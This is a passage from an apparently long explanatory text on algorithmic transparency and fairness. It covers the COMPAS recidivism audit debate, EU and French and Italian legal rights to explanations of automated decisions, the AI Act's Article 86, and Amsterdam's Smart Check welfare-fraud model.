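Seven weeks before the ruling, the investigative news organisation ProPublica published a test of COMPAS that didn't require the formula. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. Reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth with public criminal records. In a random sample of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong.

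The reporters counted people as re-offending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, ignoring traffic tickets and missed court dates. They calculated error rates for 7,214 people, treating both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not re-offend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of those, rated higher risk | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
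| Re-offended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Of those, rated low risk | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| Rated higher risk | 2,174 | 854 |
| Of those, re-offended | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

ProPublica emphasised the false positives: among people who did not re-offend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. False negatives were much more common for white defendants, who were more often rated low risk among people who did re-offend. COMPAS therefore tended to overestimate the risk for black defendants and underestimate it for white ones.

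Northpointe replied that black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to re-offend. The last row of the table supports this, since black and white defendants rated higher-risk re-offended at similar rates. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder published in a journal on the federal courts' website, also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias.

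### How both claims can be true

The two sides used different measures of fairness, which can conflict, as they did for the lender's two age groups. To see why, consider an invented example in which a tool rates 100 people in each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Of those, re-offended | 30 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 50 | 80 |
| Of those, re-offended | 10 (20%) | 16 (20%) |
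| Did not re-offend | 60 | 72 |
| Of those, rated high risk | 20 (33%) | 8 (11%) |

A high rating means a 60% chance of re-offending in both groups, and a low rating means a 20% chance, as Northpointe would want. But people in group A who do not re-offend are three times as likely to get a high rating as those in group B. More people in group A re-offend (40, compared with 28 in group B), so the tool gives more of them high ratings, and four in ten of those ratings are wrong.

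Let *p* be the share of a group that re-offends, *v* the share of its high ratings that prove correct, and *s* the share of its re-offenders who get a high rating. Then

false-positive rate = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*)/*v*] × *s*.

For group A this is (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.75, or 33%. If two groups have the same *v* and *s* but different values of *p*, their false-positive rates must differ unless the tool never wrongly rates anyone high risk or never rates a re-offender high risk.

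Officials could reduce the gap by changing 30 randomly chosen high ratings in group A to low. Group A's false-positive rate would fall to 13%, close to group B's. But 35% of the people with low ratings in group A would then re-offend, compared with 20% in group B, so a judge could no longer interpret the ratings the same way for both groups.

For a defendant who would not re-offend, the false-positive rate is the chance of being wrongly rated high-risk. A judge looking at a high rating needs to know how often such ratings are correct. The two therefore have reason to prefer different measures, and the audit's results couldn't establish which measure to use.

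Both measures also depend on arrests. If two groups commit the same number of crimes but police catch more of the offenders in group A, people with equal scores could be equally likely to be arrested, even though the scores exaggerate how many crimes group A commits. Neither ProPublica's table nor the COMPAS formula would reveal this.

### Attempts to match or reconstruct the score

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether people could predict recidivism as well as COMPAS. They recruited 400 people online and gave each 50 short descriptions of real defendants. The participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that Dressel and Farid had described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, when most of those items concern a person's needs and do not affect the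 risk scores. The objection corrects their description of the model but doesn't change how accurate its predictions were.

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to recover part of the formula. Northpointe's guide for practitioners presents the violence score as a weighted sum but omits the weights. According to the guide, the score falls with age and age at first arrest, and rises with a history of violence, problems with work or education, and failures on supervision.

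The researchers looked for people with no known criminal history before their current arrest, who should have the lowest possible score for their age. If the guide's equation were correct, those scores would form a straight line when plotted against age, but they formed a curve. The raw violence score, which COMPAS then converts to a 1-to-10 scale, appeared to fall by about 0.2 for each year of age up to 21, but by only 0.025 a year after 48.

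Rudin and colleagues used this result to challenge another of ProPublica's claims, that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score even after adjusting for age, sex, criminal record and later re-offending. They argued that ProPublica had wrongly assumed a straight-line relationship between age and score. ProPublica's published model actually used three age brackets, but brackets that wide could also miss a steep fall in scores among young people. After the researchers subtracted their estimate of the effect of age, adding race barely improved their predictions of the remaining score. They also found that a rule anyone could read, based only on age, would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure of error rates.

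The researchers who reconstructed the formula had no data on education, employment or drug use, and could not check their guesses against the real one. Northpointe answered that its equation was an informal description, and that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker repeated part of the analysis with arrests and found a somewhat clearer link to criminal history.

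ProPublica had also made a mistake in its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica's two-year files included too many re-offenders. The mistake inflated the re-offending rates and the share of higher-risk ratings that proved correct, but not the false-positive and false-negative rates. Other researchers could find such errors because ProPublica had published its data and code.

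### What the audit could not check

Like the lender's table, ProPublica's averages showed a gap between groups but could not show whether COMPAS had scored a particular person correctly. Rudin and colleagues found people with long criminal records who had received the lowest possible score, including a man with cocaine trafficking and a felony battery on his record. Someone may have entered the wrong data, or the formula may have given his record little weight.

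Glenn Rodríguez was refused parole and only afterwards noticed an error on his COMPAS form. He could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the error had affected his score. By contrast, the applicant in the earlier lending example, whose late payment the credit bureau had recorded twice, could have recalculated the score from the published rule. The Wisconsin justices thought it important that Loomis could check his answers, but Rodríguez's case shows that finding a wrong answer may not be enough to get a decision changed.

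In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, published in 2022, describes COMPAS as one of the most used risk assessment tools in the United States. Northpointe has said that every agency using its tools has full access to the variables and scoring process, but Rudin and colleagues point out that this access does not extend to the people being scored. They also reported in 2020 that the company was trying to make its model public under a patent.

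Legal criticism has also continued on other grounds. Karp (2023), in the *Stanford Law Review*, argues that general risk tools raise problems under the constitutional protection of speech and association because they use factors unrelated to the defendant's offence. COMPAS, for instance, includes a question about how many of a person's friends take illegal drugs.

### Objections to publishing an algorithm

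In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, De Laat (2017) starts from the position that the public should be able to see an algorithm's data, model and use, and then considers four objections.

The first is privacy, because data that an organisation releases for scrutiny can end up with data brokers. De Laat would therefore let only oversight bodies inspect whole datasets, while individuals could see their own entries. This is a serious objection to publishing defendants' interview answers, but not to publishing the COMPAS formula, which contains no one's personal data.

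The second objection is gaming. If tax officials publish the warning signs they look for, such as unusually large charitable donations, evaders can avoid those signs while still owing the tax, which makes the signs less useful. The objection applies to only some of the COMPAS inputs, because a defendant who knew the formula could lie about work or friends in the interview but could not become older or erase an arrest. De Laat also worries that publishing a model that uses race or religion could stigmatise whole groups.

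The third is competition. Companies say that secrecy protects their investment, and European courts also have to weigh this claim against the rights of people who want an explanation. De Laat notes that open-source software firms survive without secrecy, but doubts that most companies will follow them. Rudin and colleagues reply that simple public models predict re-offending about as well as COMPAS, so courts don't need to offer secrecy as an incentive. Their rejoinder gives an example rule that predicts a new arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They don't recommend using this rule, but anyone can read it and object to it.

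The last objection is that publishing a model achieves little if nobody can understand it, as with a large neural network. De Laat accepts this and recommends interpretable models where possible. The objection is weak for COMPAS, which Northpointe itself describes as a fairly simple statistical model.

De Laat concludes that, for now, oversight bodies should normally see everything and keep it confidential, while people affected by a decision should get a full explanation of it. An oversight body could have told the Wisconsin court how COMPAS used gender without giving the formula to Northpointe's competitors. It could also have recalculated Rodríguez's score. But the public would have to trust the body's competence and independence, and outside researchers could not check its work as they checked ProPublica's.

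The two parts of the proposal also conflict when the model is simple. If each person learns exactly how a weighted sum produced their score, a few people can compare explanations and work out the weights. Keeping the formula secret would then require vaguer explanations, which might not have helped Rodríguez.

### Whether human judges are more transparent

Loomis could not see how COMPAS reached its score, but he could not see the judge's thinking either. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that critics hold algorithms to a standard that people don't meet. People often rely on hunches and first impressions when they decide on loans or judge the risk of re-offending. They are also often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. The limits on fairness in the example of groups A and B also apply to a human judge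 who sorts people by risk.

Society accepts a judge's stated reasons without asking for a description of the judge's brain. Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining behaviour: by physics, by design, or by beliefs and desires. People normally justify their actions by their beliefs and desires. Someone who stays home on Saturday might explain that they want to save money for a house, and describing their neurons would not make the choice clearer. Zerilli and colleagues want a right to explanations of algorithmic decisions, but think these should resemble ordinary reasons. If regulators insist on inspecting a system's internal workings, they may exclude accurate systems and leave the work to people who are no easier to inspect.

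Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*. Their main example is the crash of a Boeing 737 Max 8 that killed 189 people. A faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle, and an automatic system pushed the nose down. To prevent another crash, an engineer needs to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor. It would not help to say that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it.

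People's behaviour sometimes needs this kind of explanation too, as when a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily. But engineers can usually inspect and change an algorithm's design far more easily than anyone can inspect or change a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people bear more responsibility for how algorithms decide than for how other people decide, and should by default demand more transparency from algorithms. They allow exceptions, such as when this demand would block a powerful but opaque system that could lead to a breakthrough.

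The Loomis case supports Zerilli and colleagues on this point. The sentencing judge later said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on that statement. If Zerilli and colleagues are right about how poorly people know their own motives, the judge could have been sincere but mistaken, and nobody could repeat the sentencing without the score to check. Northpointe could have run COMPAS again with Loomis's gender or one of his answers changed, and shown the court the difference.

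## European law: what a person refused by an algorithm must be told

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on Eric Loomis's sentence without learning how COMPAS calculated his scores. In the European Union, a company that lets an algorithm refuse someone must explain the refusal, and claiming a trade secret is not enough to avoid this. The duty comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018. These articles matter most:

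- Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. When a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the decision.
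- Article 15(1)(h) lets a person demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. Articles 13 and 14 oblige companies to provide it even if nobody asks.
- Article 12 requires companies to give all this information concisely and in plain language.

The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, part of the regulation's introduction, but in none of these articles. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create rights, so lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation.

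### When a credit score counts as a decision

A German lender refused a man credit because of his score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. He asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the lender would have to explain a calculation it had never seen, while SCHUFA, which could have explained it, would have no duty to do so under Article 22 of the GDPR.

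The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The data protection lawyer Ruth Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 then fall on the agency as well as the lender. If a clerk at the bank mostly follows the score, the agency can no longer escape these duties by arguing that the clerk made the final choice. It is less clear how closely the clerk has to follow the score.

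### The refused phone contract

SCHUFA left open what an agency must tell the person it has scored. That question reached the CJEU from Austria, where a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in the judgment as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which rated her as unable to afford the contract.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain its logic. D&B had already told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it went to court arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand her score. The ruling became final, and CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it. D&B had provided nothing new since the ruling,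 but the city replied that the company had done its duty, so CK sued.

The Administrative Court in Vienna then noticed a contradiction, which was a more serious problem than vagueness. The information D&B had sent CK included a score that showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had refused her a contract because D&B's assessment found her not creditworthy. At least on the evidence so far, D&B had described a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

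The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought D&B should disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the exact ranges within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone aged 25 to 30 gets the same points (the ages are an invented example)

The expert also wanted a list of the scores D&B had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the written formula matched the results. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure, and what happens if the material includes trade secrets or other people's data.

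### What counts as meaningful information

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025) settled an old argument by holding that Article 15 of the GDPR contains a "genuine right to an explanation". Philosophers disagree about what could ground such a right, but the court derived it from the right to contest automated decisions, which people can't exercise effectively if they don't understand the reasons for those decisions. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data.

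The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. A company could not comply by giving a sensible argument for the refusal that had played no part in the computation, though defenders of justifiability would accept such an argument. The CJEU added that if D&B's real assessment differed from the "equal weighting" version it had sent CK, D&B had to explain the difference.

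The judges also held that a company does not meet its duty merely by handing over a complex formula, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. An invented credit formula shows why. Suppose an agency estimates the chance that a customer will pay as

1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*), where *z* = 0.04 × age + 0.9 × area rating − 1.5 × recent moves − 1,

*e* is about 2.718, and the area rating runs from 0 to 1. The operator requires a chance of at least 50%. A 25-year-old with an area rating of 0.6 who has moved house once has *z* = −0.96, which gives a chance of 28%. Although this explanation is correct, most customers could not use it.

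The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could instead find it sufficient for D&B to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. In the invented case, the agency could say that it used the customer's age, area and recent moves, and that the customer would have reached 63% without the move. It could add that the best area rating would have raised the figure only to 35%, and that with the same area rating and move, the customer would have had to be 49 to pass. This explanation is shorter than the formula and more useful for contesting the refusal, for example if the agency had recorded a move that never happened. Glenn Rodríguez, who found an error on his COMPAS form, needed this kind of information but could not get it.

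An agency can also produce such statements without understanding its own system, by changing one item in the customer's record, running the system again and reporting the new result. The statement will be true even if the system is a neural network that nobody can read. But the agency has to choose which changes to report. With 30 yes-or-no facts about a customer, it could test each change alone in 30 runs and every pair of changes in 435, but there are over a billion possible combinations. It could also leave out an embarrassing change, telling the customer about the house move but not that a different sex would have changed the result too. The ruling limits this choice by requiring the agency, however complex its system, to describe its procedure and principles so that people can understand which of their data it used.

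CK would still have trouble finding out whether D&B's explanation was true. The Vienna court had asked whether a person must be able to check this, and the CJEU did not require it. Under another part of Article 15, CK can check whether D&B has her correct address. To check the explanation, she would need something like the expert's list, including the formula or other people's scores.

### Trade secrets and other people's data

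If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests in the case and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU accepted that the right of access has limits, but held that they cannot justify withholding all information. Austrian law had denied access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled this incompatible with the GDPR, because a country cannot decide the outcome of every such conflict in advance.

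This resembles de Laat's proposal that oversight bodies see everything while the people affected get an explanation. It would have changed the argument in Wisconsin, where the justices accepted a trade secret claim and never saw the weights. It also lets a judge or official with a competent expert discover that a company's explanation is unfaithful, even if the applicant never sees the formula. But few people would pursue a case that far. CK won her first ruling in 2019, and more than five years later the CJEU sent her dispute over a €10 phone contract back to Vienna for a decision.

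### The French rule on algorithms that revise themselves

French law adds restrictions for public authorities. In 2018 parliament adapted its data protection law to the GDPR and allowed authorities to make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged this before the Conseil constitutionnel, which checks laws against the constitution. They argued that officials would give up judging individual cases, and that a self-learning algorithm can change its rules, so that the authority no longer knows which rule it applied to someone.

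The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the provision that allows such decisions, on the understanding that the authority sets the rules and criteria in advance. Three conditions apply to a decision based only on an algorithm:

- The authority must state in the decision that it used an algorithm, and must explain the algorithm's main features on request. If it can't communicate how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not base a decision on the algorithm alone.
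- The person must be able to appeal to the authority, which may not rely only on the algorithm when it reconsiders. A judge can also demand the algorithm's features.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, political opinions or health.

Paragraph 71 deals with self-learning. The authority must have mastery (*maîtrise*) of the algorithm and its changes, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form ("en détail et sous une forme intelligible"), how it processed their case. The Conseil constitutionnel concludes that an authority may not base an individual administrative decision solely on algorithms that can themselves revise the rules they apply ("des algorithmes susceptibles de réviser eux-mêmes les règles qu'ils appliquent") without the control and validation of the body responsible for the processing ("sans le contrôle et la validation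 du responsable du traitement").

This restriction is narrower than a ban on machine learning. It does not cover private companies, or officials who consult an algorithm and then make the decision themselves. Suppose one welfare office trains a model in January and leaves it unchanged for a year, while another lets its model learn from new claims every night. If the second office refuses a claim on Tuesday, the rule behind the refusal may no longer exist by Friday. That office cannot base decisions solely on the model unless it controls and validates the changes. The first office avoids this problem, but it must still explain each refusal in detail, which could also rule out a large neural network.

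The decision does not define validation. An office might test each night's update and approve it if the error rate had not risen. That would satisfy a reliabilist, but probably not the Conseil constitutionnel, which wants officials to master the algorithm so that they can explain it. An error rate does not explain why a particular person was refused. The French rule is also stricter about secrets than the GDPR ruling, because it bars decisions based solely on a secret algorithm without weighing competing interests.

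### Italian teachers and a program nobody explained

Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato, reached its position in disputes over teachers' postings. In 2015 the education ministry began hiring teachers under an extraordinary national plan and used software to allocate the posts. A group of upper secondary teachers received posts in lower secondary schools, in subjects they had never taught and in provinces far from home. Weeks later, in the next phase of the plan, lower-ranked teachers got the jobs the first group had wanted, close to home.

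The teachers could not tell why the results looked absurd, because the ministry had not explained how the program worked. The program might have ignored the teachers' preferences, which the law required the ministry to go through in order. Or it might have worked correctly on the posts available in the first phase, and the results looked absurd because the plan opened better posts afterwards to people lower on the list.

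The Consiglio di Stato's judgment n. 2270 (2019) found for them. The judges wrote that authorities should generally be encouraged to use automation for large, standardised procedures, because it is faster and excludes careless or dishonest officials. But they treated the algorithm as an administrative rule written in mathematics, so it must be *conoscibile*, or knowable, in all its aspects: who wrote it, how they developed it, how it decides, what priorities it follows and which data it treats as relevant. The authority has to translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges can read it. Judges must be able to review the program's construction and data, and whether the rule is reasonable.

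In that case the judges also had results that seemed to break the law on preferences. They had less evidence in the Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), about teachers whom a program had transferred to distant provinces although posts were free nearer home. The ministry argued that the program simply turned its instructions into mathematics. The judges answered that an authority must prove this, not assume it. They held that the procedure was invalid because it was impossible to understand how the program had assigned the posts. They also rejected commercial secrecy, because companies that supply software for exercising public power accept the transparency that comes with it.

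The December ruling added that a person must be able to check, confirm or overturn an algorithm's decision, and cited the Loomis case as an example of this principle. It also allowed authorities to use algorithms where officials have discretion, whereas the April judgment had endorsed them mainly for routine work. Neither ruling bans systems that learn. The April judgment mentions deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and calls for authorities to keep testing and updating such systems. An authority would still have to translate what the network had learned into a legal rule, which may be impossible.

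Italian courts have continued to take this approach. La Nuova Procedura Civile (2023), a legal journal, reports a ruling on staff transfers in which the court faulted the authority for failing to show that the algorithm had worked lawfully, rather than for choosing to use one.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's right leaves a large gap because it covers only solely automated decisions. If a personnel manager reads an AI system's ranking of job applicants, interviews some and rejects the others after reflection, the decision may not be solely automated. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers such cases in *Article 86*, published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk.

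Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation, which the Act calls the deployer, must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, except those used in critical infrastructure. Other laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

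BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues that the explanations must let consumers challenge decisions effectively. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published a more sceptical view, that the right may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and is secondary to the GDPR. The article's wording gives this view some support, since an explanation of "the role of the AI system" could be a single sentence saying that the manager used a ranking as one factor among several, without explaining how the system ranked anyone.

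It is also unclear how Article 86 applies to a case like CK's. If a credit agency runs the system and sends a phone company only a number, the phone company may not be deploying an AI system, and the agency isn't the one refusing the contract. A narrow reading of Article 86 would reopen the gap that the SCHUFA ruling closed, although CK could still use the GDPR.

The date from which Article 86 applies is also uncertain. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. On 27 July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and amended the Act. It postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, the main rules on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The regulation's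 preamble explains that technical standards and national supervision were late.

Article 86 is in Chapter IX and is not among the amendments listed in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. On a literal reading, people have therefore had this right since August 2026. The opposing argument is that the provision classifying systems as high-risk is in section 1 of Chapter III, so until December 2027 there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover. The literal reading seems to me to fit the text better, but it is awkward for deployers, who would owe explanations before the makers of these systems have to give them the necessary documentation.

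The same package of proposals would also amend the GDPR. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that Parliament and the Council of the EU were still negotiating those amendments when the AI changes took effect, so the amendments had not altered the right that CK relied on.

### If the owner cannot explain the system

The rules ask for different kinds of process transparency, and they treat an unexplainable system differently.

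| Rule | What the owner must open up | If the owner cannot explain the system |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15 | The computation: which data the system used and the principles it applied to this person | Complexity is no excuse, but showing how other data would have changed the result may be enough |
| French decision of 2018 | The computation in detail, and control over any changes to it | An authority may not use it as the sole basis for a decision |
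| Italian rulings of 2019 | The development process and the computation, translated into a legal rule | A court can annul the result |
| AI Act Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The deployer can comply if its staff had reasons of their own that they can state |

A private lender with an unreadable neural network is in the best position to comply, because it can rerun the network with altered data. Relying on a post-hoc explanation from a program like LIME is riskier, since the explanation may not reflect the principles the network actually applied. An Italian ministry with the same network would have to state a legal rule that it may not know. A French welfare office could keep using the network for advice, provided that an official really decides. If the official approves every recommendation, the office has complied in form only, and a claimant would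 need the record of many decisions to prove it.

None of these rights entitles a refused person to that record or to the system's error rates for different groups. CK could learn why D&B gave her that rating, but not whether the system wrongly rejects women or young people more often than others. The list of other people's scores that the Vienna expert wanted would have come closest to showing this, but under the CJEU's ruling a court or authority decides how much of it she may see.

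## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: an openly documented system and its trial

When Amsterdam tried to automate part of its welfare checks, outsiders eventually got the model and its error rates, which a refused person cannot demand under EU law. Dutch authorities had a particular reason to be open. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits, and over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the entire government resigned in 2021.

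Authorities now describe many of their algorithms in algorithm registers, public websites that list each algorithm's purpose, the data it uses, the risks its owners considered and who makes the final decision. Amsterdam keeps its own register, and the Netherlands also has a national one.

### The entry on illegal holiday rentals

Supporters of value-based transparency criticised Amsterdam's entry on illegal holiday rentals for giving no accuracy figure under "performance". The entry gave none under its other headings either.

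To help employees understand the algorithm, the city used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each piece of data raised or lowered the suspicion score. The city concluded that an employee could always understand the basis of a risk assessment, but offered no evidence that employees did. Experiments have found that SHAP only marginally improves people's ability to predict a model's outputs or make correct decisions. On discrimination, the city acknowledged that the algorithm could disadvantage a group even without data on who belonged to it, and promised to investigate this with a standard software toolkit during a pilot. The toolkit contains several measures of fairness that can conflict, and the city didn't specify in the entry which one it would use. On human oversight, the entry mentioned training and a work instruction against trusting the algorithm too much.

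Critics can learn from all this what the city worried about and ask what it found. But a resident could not tell from the entry whether the algorithm sent inspectors to the right houses.

### How Smart Check selected applications

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check (*Slimme Check*) in 2019. Normally a caseworker checks each welfare application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. The city wanted a model to make this first selection. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them, and projected that this would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer*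 (2025) describes the aim as protecting vulnerable people, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

The Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The statistics are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each input, or feature, and adds up the results. Suppose an applicant's total starts at −0.3, previous benefits add 0.4, modest savings subtract 0.2, and three registered addresses add 0.5. The formula 1/(1 + *e*^−0.4) converts the total of 0.4 to a risk score of 0.60. Smart Check flagged scores above 0.56, the only real figure in this example, so this application would go to an investigator. If the addresses had added nothing, the score would have been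 0.48 and the application would not have been flagged. An employee can read such a model one feature at a time, and the curves can capture patterns that the single weights in the lender's rule could not, such as a fifth address making a large difference when a second makes none.

Smart Check used 15 features, including previous applications and benefits, total assets, and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic background just as the mortgage applicants' addresses stood in for race.

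### Testing and correcting the model

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, labeled by outcome. Those outcomes depended on what investigators had considered suspicious, and the city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. If investigators had been wrong about one ethnic group more often than about others, the model could learn the same mistake.

The city measured fairness by the false-positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. It chose this measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The figures for the original model, converted here to 1,000 applicants in each group, show how much the choice of measure matters.

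| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Chance of a flag for someone who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by every measure except the third, the share of flags that were wrong, which was higher for Dutch applicants. The city's own measure also doesn't account for how many people in each group needed no investigation, which was about 530 of the 1,000 Dutch applicants and about 403 of the non-Dutch. If the model had wrongly flagged 150 people in each group, the city would have counted it as fair, but a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would still have had a 37% chance of being flagged, compared with 28% for a Dutch one.

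In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city measured its caseworkers' errors in the same way, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

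The team then reweighted the training records, so that some counted for more than others when the model learned. As an invented example, suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants in the records deserved investigation, and 60 of 100 non-Western ones did. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups appear to contain 50 such applicants. Among the applicants who did not deserve investigation, the Western ones count for less and the non-Western ones for more. Features that merely indicate where someone comes from then become less useful to the model for predicting who deserves investigation.

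After the reweighting, the false-positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. The city's internal tests also found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the original model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that these parents fared even worse under the new one. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

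### Objections before the pilot

The city consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved. The Participatieraad, an advisory council of up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, did not approve. The Smart Check team presented the model to the council in late 2021, explained the data and the bias analysis, and answered questions.

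In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, summarises three objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of risk, and it thought the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without enough transparency or democratic control. It also considered processing everyone's personal data disproportionate when the aim was to catch a small number of irregularities. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%, or about 48 out of 1,600. Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud but are a weaker reason to send an investigator to someone's home.

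The team removed age and some other variables, and continued. Members of the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. The project manager, Paul de Koning, thought there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to support the plan.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, raised a technical problem with the correction. Equal treatment of migrants on average does not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular neighbourhood. The city could test each combination of traits, but every added trait would make the groups smaller and the biases harder to detect. He also doubted whether the city may use people's past behaviour at all to predict what they will do.

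### The live pilot and the decision to stop

The pilot took place in the spring and summer of 2023, and the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. Accounts differ on the role of caseworkers. MIT Technology Review describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city could no longer compare the two. *Researchworthiness*, the city's description in the Algorithm Register, may explain the difference. It says that after the model labelled an application, an enforcement employee checked whether it deserved investigation. This check can reveal that an application was wrongly flagged, but it can't show whom a caseworker would have flagged without the model.

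The city had hoped the model would reduce the number of investigations, but it mostly led to more. The model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation, and its bias had changed direction.

| | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
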